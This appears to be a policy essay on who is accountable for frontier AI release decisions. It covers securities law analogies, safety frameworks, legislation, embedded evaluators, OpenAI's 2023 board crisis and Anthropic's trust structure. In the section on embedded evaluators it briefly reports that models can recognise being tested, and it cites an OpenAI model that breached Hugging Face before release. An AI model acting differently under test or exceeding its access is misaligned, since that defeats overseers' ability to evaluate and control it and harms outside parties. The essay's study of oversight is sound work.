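After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and chief financial officers to personally certify their companies' financial reports. Both officers must state that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An officer who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison.

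A chief executive who has signed a report can't easily claim that he never read it, but he can still claim that his subordinates deceived him. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. He argued that his staff had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

The effect of the signatures themselves is hard to measure because Congress tightened the rules on auditors and audit committees in the same Act and applied the new requirements to almost all listed companies. Any later improvement in company accounts could have come from the other changes.

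Research on bank risk officers compares organisations with different arrangements. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large American banks on the strength of their risk management. They based the score on whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active and experienced the board's risk committee was. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 crisis were less exposed to extreme losses during it and had fewer bad loans.

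But banks choose their own risk officers, so a cautious bank may both appoint a powerful one and avoid bad loans, without either causing the other. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods to try to separate these explanations, but these are less conclusive than an experiment. Their finding is also more about the officer's standing than about naming someone, so it gives little reason to expect much from an AI developer that makes a junior employee its risk owner.

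### The danger of a scapegoat

A named person may get the blame for something they could not control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

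A head of safety could be responsible for biological risk while the chief executive sets the launch date and the testing budget. After an outbreak, she could take the blame for limits he had set.

The danger of blaming a named person unfairly depends on how much power comes with the post. OpenAI's chief executive can refuse a release, so it would be fair to blame him for approving a dangerous one. But OpenAI's framework lets him delegate the decision to a subordinate, even shortly before a risky launch, and it might be unfair to blame that subordinate. xAI's risk owners are even more exposed to unfair blame, because they have no stated power to stop a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can refuse a release, but might lose the post for doing so.

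The British regime reduces the danger by judging managers on whether they took reasonable steps, so a manager who asked the right questions and was unlucky has a defence. The regulators can punish the firm as well as the individual, and TSB paid nearly 600 times as much as Abarca. Naming a manager doesn't excuse the directors, and most firms in the 2020 survey thought individual responsibility complemented the board's.

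A company could still write its list of responsibilities so that any blame would fall on someone it was willing to lose. A British bank has to show its list to the regulators, who can challenge it.

### How AI frameworks compare with these regimes

Frontier safety frameworks most resemble the British regime in writing down who is responsible for what. Anthropic's list of the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties resembles a statement of responsibilities. OpenAI requires its chief executive or a delegate to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, which is a little like certifying a company's accounts. Both companies also have staff prepare written evidence before a decision, so the decision-maker has something to question.

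A British bank has to tell its regulator who holds each senior role, and for now a regulator has to approve that person. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks identify the decision-maker only by office, and neither provides for an outsider to check whether that person is competent or has a conflict of interest.

The frameworks also don't define what reasonable care means for the person who decides. Microsoft's good-faith check on testing comes closest. At most developers, it would be hard to show that a chief executive had failed in their duty by relying on a weak test, whereas the regulator was able to show that Abarca had failed in his by relying on a letter. The companies don't set personal fines either, and California's AI law places its duties on the developer.

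British firms must also ask a senior manager's previous employers about his or her conduct over the past six years. An executive who ignored a safety warning at one AI developer could take a similar job at another, and neither developer's framework would require anyone to mention it.

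## The case that a named executive must answer to someone outside the company

At a company such as OpenAI, the chief executive can decide whether to release a model, appoint his advisers and approve changes to the rules he follows. If the company released a model that helped someone make a pathogen, the public would know which office should have approved the release. But nobody outside the company would necessarily have the right to question the person who held that office.

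By Bovens's definition, an executive in this position is identified but not accountable. The directors can question him, but they may have their own reasons to be lenient. The company earns the revenue from a launch, while most of the harm from an outbreak would fall on people who never bought its products. Even directors who examine the evidence honestly could give too little weight to those people. An outside overseer has less reason to favour the company.

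Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley made the best-known version of this argument in *The Economist* in May 2024. Both had been on the OpenAI board that removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, days before he returned to the job. They had joined the board hoping that OpenAI's structure, in which a nonprofit controlled the company, could be a model for others. They came to believe that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They argued that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI safely, it was OpenAI. They wanted governments to start building effective regulation independently of the leading AI companies, which might otherwise shape the rules to suit themselves.

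Toner and McCauley had lost a dispute with the chief executive they were criticising, and they were generalising from one company. Their example still counts against the claim that a well-designed board is enough to hold an executive to account, because OpenAI had designed its board to do that. It doesn't show that a regulator would have judged any particular release better.

Others have also concluded that self-regulation is not enough. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cited the turmoil on OpenAI's board as evidence. In May 2026, newspapers reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee tests of powerful models before release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, called this a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*).

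### Whether outsiders know enough to judge

Developers and their allies have replied that outsiders lack the knowledge and speed to make these decisions. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI developer Inflection, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *The AI power paradox* that AI was so complex and moving so fast that governments would find it "almost impossible" to make relevant rules in time. They warned that governments might never catch up unless they did so soon, which is a reason to act quickly rather than leave the companies alone.

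The objection about speed is strongest against a regulator that has to approve every release. Company staff may have worked with a model for months, while an official might get a long report and a few weeks to read it. A company may also need to withdraw a model within hours of discovering a new way around its filters. But an overseer can leave the decision to the company, then question it and act on the answer, which takes less speed and technical knowledge than running the tests.

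The objection about knowledge is also weaker for biological weapons than it sounds. OpenAI wrote in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that the US government has capabilities that "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and expertise in defending against biological weapons. The company knows what its model can do, but the government may know more about who is trying to build a weapon and which steps they find difficult, and a chief executive deciding alone would lack that information.

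A third reply concerns secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. This is a good reason not to publish a test showing exactly which questions about pathogens get past a filter, but a poor reason to withhold the test from an overseer who can keep it confidential.

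### An auditor who reports to the board

A company could improve its own oversight without waiting for a regulator. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposed a team of auditors who work for the company but report to the board instead of to management. They would form part of the Three Lines Model, a way of dividing up risk management that most listed companies use. In this model, the teams that build and sell a product manage its risks, and specialists in risk and compliance help and challenge them. The internal auditors do neither job and tell the board whether the company's risk management works.

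Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for most of what they know. A chief risk officer might report that a model's filters are strong, and the head of internal audit would tell the directors how far to trust that report. In the running example, an auditor could ask who chose the filter tests and whether anyone had left out the hard ones. The auditor could also attend the meetings where staff discuss the scores, interview the evaluator who objected, and take her concern to the board without the chief executive's permission.

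Schuett thought auditors could also check whether a developer was following its own safety framework. A pause would be so expensive that everyone involved would have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate, and they might follow the required steps only superficially. He noted that OpenAI's directors reportedly felt Altman had withheld information from them before they removed him, though he did not claim that auditors would have changed the outcome.

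Executives often find informal ways to influence auditors, and few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Audits can also delay a release, by weeks or months in Schuett's estimate if the auditors find serious faults in a risk assessment. Studies in other industries have linked internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors.

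When he wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have such a team, based on public information. He did not want to rely on companies volunteering, and expected that regulation would eventually be necessary. The proposal also assumes that the board will act on bad news from the auditors, which it may not do if the chief executive controls the directors.

### What developers must do under five sets of rules

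Governments have used promises, a code and laws to put some of these checks in place. The most important are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. None of them appears to require a developer to publicly name the person who approves a release.

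| Rules | Must the developer identify who is responsible? | Who enforces them? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | It must assign roles, but need not name anyone | Nobody | None |
| EU code | It must assign risk management to particular executives or similar managers | European Commission, under the AI Act | The higher of 3% of worldwide turnover and €15 million |
| SB 53 | It must describe its internal governance | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
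| RAISE Act | The requirement to designate senior staff appears to have gone | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | It must have a checking team and a board committee | Nobody | None |

In Seoul, companies promised to develop internal accountability and governance frameworks and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources", but each company could decide what the roles were. They also promised to explain how outsiders such as governments and academics took part in assessing risks, if they did. Some companies had not published a framework by the end of 2025, and nobody had the power to penalise them.

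The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more demanding. It divides risk management among executives, auditors and the board in a way that resembles the Three Lines Model. It also requires developers to give these people enough resources and to promote a healthy risk culture. That would help a head of safety whose chief executive made her responsible for biological risk but gave her only a week for testing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety and security chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

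Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the obligations behind it are law. According to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), they have applied since August 2025, and the code is the default way to show compliance. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine companies, but not their executives, for violations. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power is closer to a veto than anything an American regulator has, though the Commission would probably use it after a release.

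In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that greater transparency could advance accountability, competition and public trust. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Large developers must publish a framework that covers their internal governance, but they do not have to assign decisions to an individual. The attorney general enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

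The attorney general can also seek a penalty if a developer fails to follow its own framework. In principle, a company that promised its chief executive would approve each dangerous model could break the law by letting a product manager do it. But developers choose how much to put in the document that the law covers, so a company can identify its decision-maker in a voluntary document, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and say less in the enforceable one.

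Legislators also weakened the bill before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. TSB, the British bank whose computer migration failed, paid more than fifty times the new maximum. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and once she has made an initial case the developer has to disprove it, according to the law firm Steptoe. An outside tester on contract, who might be the person most willing to criticise a chief executive, lacks that protection. Members of the public can't sue over the law's other requirements.

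New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and the amended Act does not seem to include that requirement. It sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, but does not take effect until January 2027.

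Enforcement elsewhere has barely begun. Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have announced a fine against a frontier developer under these rules. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A company that writes its own framework can word it loosely enough to make a breach hard to prove.

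### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. internal controls to monitor what models can do and how they behave, covering dangers such as biological weapons and unintended hacking;
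2. an internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Six named people signed the accord, but it gives none of them a particular duty. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company, although its framework makes the chief executive or a delegate responsible for release decisions.

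The board committee could still help, because under the accord it would receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditor without having to know what to ask for, as OpenAI's committee may have to now. In the running example, the directors might learn that the filters had faced only easy tests even if the chief executive preferred not to tell them. But they might not learn this until after the release, because the companies did not promise to complete the audit or consult the committee beforehand. The auditor would also judge only whether the controls worked as intended, not whether the chief executive was right to accept the remaining risk.

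Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, pointed out that several signatories were already following some of these practices. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The companies accepted only that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

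The accord's supporters disagreed about how much it had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". Amodei's description fits better, because a company that ignored all four layers would face bad publicity, and perhaps a stronger case for legislation, but no penalty.

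### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have been working on stronger rules. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI's blueprint appeared in June alongside a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. By early December there were three major proposals, according to the policy publication Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The proposals, none of which is law, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

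The proposals differ in how much they would let the chief executive decide. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, so the executive's decision would no longer be final. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, although the regulator could still block a model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain harms their models cause to other people. This liability would give a company's directors a reason to question the chief executive, but the executive would not necessarily pay anything personally.

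Amodei has proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to slow the most advanced development. His proposal weakens the reply that outsiders could not contribute, because he is a chief executive who makes these decisions himself. He did not include a duty to name a responsible executive, but legislators could easily add one, since Anthropic and OpenAI already identify the office.

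### How outsiders grade the developers

With no regulator to grade AI companies, two nonprofits have been doing so. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked eight experts to grade eight companies. The experts used 35 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability, and drew on public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and the other companies Ds.

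SaferAI, a French organisation, rates how well companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. These grades predate Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

The two organisations agree that Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead but that neither was doing well. However, they graded mostly what companies disclosed. A developer can raise its score by describing more clearly who decides, even if that person never refuses a model, while a company with a strict internal committee may lose marks for not disclosing it. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for regulation, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether companies need more regulation. Bad grades may embarrass a chief executive, which Bovens would count as a consequence, but the executive does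 not have to explain any decisions to the graders.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more than people who read its documents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses several kinds of danger. A model may cause harm while only the company's staff are using it. The risk may depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Models can also recognise that someone is testing them. Apollo Research gives the example of an OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before the final version that outside testers would normally receive. Apollo Research has an interest in the argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the example supports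 its case.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about building and releasing it, and talk directly to employees. In the running example, embedded evaluators could hear the evaluator's objection before the chief executive decided and compare it with what he later told the board. Anthropic wrote that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility", so an executive could not excuse a bad release by saying that the embedded evaluators had been present.

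In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto METR's conclusions but can make METR remove confidential information.

METR's first reports under its new access, in November, show how much that matters. They concerned how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. In August, Anthropic had told the public that the acceleration was significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that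 the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference mattered because a threshold in Anthropic's policy depends on progress of this kind. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have checked either conclusion as thoroughly as METR did.

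Readers still can't check METR's findings themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could reveal that Anthropic had made the cuts and whether its own findings depended on the missing evidence, so readers at least know what kind of material they are taking on trust.

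It will be harder to keep evaluators independent if they come to depend on the companies they evaluate. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company, and acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund them and no standard for what they could see or report. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed the chief executive. A law could require developers to pay into a common fund and let a regulator choose the evaluators, so that no executive could choose who examined his decisions.

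## Can a board overrule the chief executive?

Regulators and outside evaluators can rarely stop a release, so a developer's directors are usually the only people with the legal power to overrule its chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their strongest power and dismissed Sam Altman. Four days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

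OpenAI's board crisis came a month before the company published its first Preparedness Framework. The directors could question Altman or replace him, but no public rule yet specified who approved a release or how the board could reverse one.

### What the directors knew in 2023

A nonprofit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI's business. Three of the directors ran the company: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner, and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Any four directors could dismiss the chief executive.

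Few company boards have had as much legal freedom to put safety ahead of profit as OpenAI's. Its directors' legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. OpenAI had warned investors to think of their money almost as a donation. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had neither a seat on the board nor a vote.

But the outside directors depended on Altman for much of what they knew. Toner later said they had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched in November 2022. They also had trouble finding out whether models had been through safety review.

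OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review important models before release. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that Altman had told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one.

Microsoft also tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the joint board's approval. According to Hagey, neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting, and the outside directors learned of it afterward from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway. When *The New York Times* asked about the test in 2024, Microsoft at first denied that it had used GPT-4, then confirmed that a small test had used the model before the joint board's review.

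A third dispute was about GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said the model did not need the joint board's review. She checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that.

Much of this comes from people who wanted Altman removed, or from reporters who spoke to them. He may have misunderstood or misremembered what others told him, which is easy to do when approvals are informal. Either way, if Altman had told the directors that the joint board had cleared a model that could help someone make a pathogen, they would have had to ask for the paperwork before believing him.

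### Four days in November

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed him from the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that day. The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered their work. They gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

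Murati became interim chief executive, but within two days she was trying to bring Altman back. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Shear said that before taking the job he had asked why the board removed Altman, and that it was not over any specific disagreement about safety.

On the Monday, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed too and apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

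*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the staff revolt as unprecedented and the pressure from investors as huge. Neither group had a vote, but they could make the directors' decision very damaging, because the nonprofit would control very little if the AI company lost its staff.

The directors still won concessions in return for giving way. Altman came back as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman regained his board seat, and both accepted an investigation. D'Angelo stayed on the board and was joined by the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left.

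### The two sides' accounts

Toner gave her fullest explanation in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied to the board. She said that on several occasions he had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it almost impossible for them to know how well those processes worked. She also said he had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that after she published a paper comparing OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, he lied to other directors to get her off the board.

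Altman saw the conflict with Toner differently. In March 2024 he said he had believed some of a former director's actions were harming OpenAI, but apologised for not handling the situation "with more grace and care". OpenAI said Altman had held the fund in his own name only because it was quick to set up that way, and that he had no financial interest in it. In January 2025 he called the whole event "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included".

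Taylor and Summers also defended Altman in *The Economist*, replying to Toner and McCauley that they had found him highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact with OpenAI. They were hardly neutral, since they owed their seats to the settlement that brought him back, but they had seen him at work more recently than his critics.

In an October 2025 deposition for *Musk v. OpenAI*, which went to trial in 2026, Sutskever testified that he had thought for at least a year about removing Altman and had waited until most of the directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He did not show it to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear.

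Parts of the testimony help Altman's side. Most of the memo's evidence came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked some of it with the people concerned. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. He thought the directors had rushed because they were inexperienced, and he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal.

He also said that executives warned the directors over the weekend that OpenAI would collapse if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner replied, as Sutskever remembered it, that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible reading of her legal duty, which was to humanity and not to the company's survival, but it was unlikely to persuade people who worked there. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, but it did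 not happen.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It criticised the directors for acting quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Altman then rejoined the board.

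The directors do not seem to have dismissed Altman for releasing a dangerous model, and Shear's statement matches the law firm's finding on that point. But they had stopped trusting what he told them about safety reviews, among other things. A board that can't believe its chief executive about safety reviews can't oversee his releases, even if it objects to none of them. The finding therefore doesn't show that the crisis had nothing to do with safety, though Altman's supporters often cite it as evidence of that.

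The new directors commissioned and summarised the investigation. The documents remain private, so outsiders can't check whether Altman misled the old board or its directors misjudged him. The finding about how those directors acted is easier to accept because Sutskever, who voted with them, gave similar testimony.

### A safety committee that included Altman

On 28 May 2024, OpenAI's next board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which had a narrower job. Several safety leaders left the company that same month. OpenAI (2024) listed Taylor as chair, with D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five senior employees also joined, including the heads of preparedness, security and alignment science, so Altman and people who worked for him made up six of the nine original members.

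The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, where Altman had another vote. Its first task was to spend 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes. This was very weak oversight of the chief executive, because if he had approved the weapons model, he would have helped decide what the board heard about his own approval. It might have been a sensible way to run an internal review, since the employees knew the systems well.

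OpenAI changed the committee's membership in September 2024. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US general who had joined in June. Altman, Taylor and the employees were no longer listed as members.

OpenAI promised in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that executives would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would also get regular reports on current and future models, including monitoring after release, and would stay in contact with the safety and security teams. This last promise matters because the directors of 2023 had learned of the India test through a chance conversation. With regular contact, an evaluator who thought the filters had faced only easy tests would have a better chance of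 reaching a director.

The company also planned a single framework with clear criteria for model launches, which the committee would approve. Under the current Preparedness Framework, the chief executive approves changes instead.

The committee reviewed the test results for OpenAI's o1 model and the criteria the company had used to decide whether it was fit for launch. OpenAI did not report that the committee had asked for any changes to that release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays until the company had put safeguards in place. He declined to say whether it had ever stopped or altered a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

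Confidentiality may help the committee, because executives may accept a delay more readily if it won't embarrass them in public. But it also prevents outsiders from telling a committee that delays dangerous models from one that approves everything. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that such companies have to publish so little that it is hard to know how well they are governed.

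### The restructuring of 2025

For much of 2024 and 2025, OpenAI wanted to change the structure that had let four directors dismiss Altman. An earlier plan would have left the nonprofit mainly giving charitable grants, with little control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change in court, and OpenAI negotiated with both.

Under the version that went ahead in October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake. According to Stokel-Walker, the agreement with California confirmed that the foundation could appoint and remove every director of the company. The agreement also gave the SSC, which became a committee of the foundation's board, its explicit power to halt releases.

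OpenAI agreed with Delaware that on safety and security questions the company's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A director who voted to hold back the weapons model would therefore not have to show that the delay made commercial sense.

The arrangement's main weakness is that the two boards overlap. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so if the foundation overruled the company, they would be overruling a board they belong to. Altman was on both boards when the restructuring took effect. Aprill thought the settlement was stronger than the earlier proposals but said that, for people in both roles, it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

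Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, so he has no vote on the company's business. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano on similar terms. Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, joined the foundation's board and the safety committee, and observes the company's board without a vote.

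Christiano should know what to ask executives for, because he has spent years working on how to evaluate advanced models. He is also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation said that in that role he recuses himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The foundation presented his appointment as building on its commitments to the attorneys general.

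He had been one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) and left in April 2024. He moved from a body that chooses directors to one that can stop a release itself, so he could deal with a dangerous model much more directly.

### How Anthropic's trust has used its power

Anthropic announced its trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's crisis. Like OpenAI's business today, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why Anthropic thought that form was not enough. The law allows directors to balance the public interest against profit, but does not make them accountable to the public. In Delaware, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how directors do this. Someone harmed by a pathogen that a model helped create could not bring such a suit over the model's release.

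The trustees therefore hold a special class of shares, Class T, that lets them elect directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes how the number of directors they could elect would rise gradually. They can now elect four of the seven directors and remove those they elect.

The trustees have sometimes been slow to fill vacancies. In 2024 *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised the trust for not replacing two trustees who had left, including Christiano, and for leaving a seat on Anthropic's board empty.

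A similar gap opened in May 2026, when Jay Kreps, a director, resigned. By early October the trust had not replaced him. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), this left three directors in seats that the trust fills: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Different groups of shareholders had elected the other three directors, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi.

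Under the rules then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. With one seat empty, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had not. He would presumably have had a conflict over his own dismissal, but a tied vote would not have removed him. The trust was entitled to a majority of the board but had given it up for at least four months by leaving a seat empty.

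The trustees change often. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, was the only one of the original five still serving in October 2026. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists three other trustees: Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who had joined that month. One seat was vacant. A new trustee will find it hard to challenge executives who have run the company since it began.

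Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of its management and investors when it announced Bernanke's appointment. Existing trustees choose new ones, but Anthropic has said they consult the company first. The founders helped choose the original trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that giving so much power to five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

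The trustees can also speak publicly. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's assessment of its progress towards its mission, ends with a commentary from the trust. A critical commentary could embarrass the chief executive without the trust having to replace anyone. But the report comes out only once a year, so the commentary would do little to stop an imminent release.

### What changed when Anthropic sold shares

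Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. In its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors, and that the trust's Class T share carries no other votes on matters put to shareholders.

The founders control most of the remaining votes through a single Class F share. Public investors share the other 49.9%, and Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote their share, its votes follow the split among public investors, according to Lichtenberg. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust's influence should grow as founders leave.

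For now, this structure protects the chief executive as well as the mission. Outside investors can't easily remove him, whether for being too cautious or for being reckless. The founders elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

The trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominations and corporate governance committee. The trust is meant to make the board more independent, but its control allowed the chief executive's sister, also an executive, to join a committee that would normally consist of outsiders. The board's safety and risk committee is better placed to question management, since Liddell and Narasimhan were its only members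 in October.

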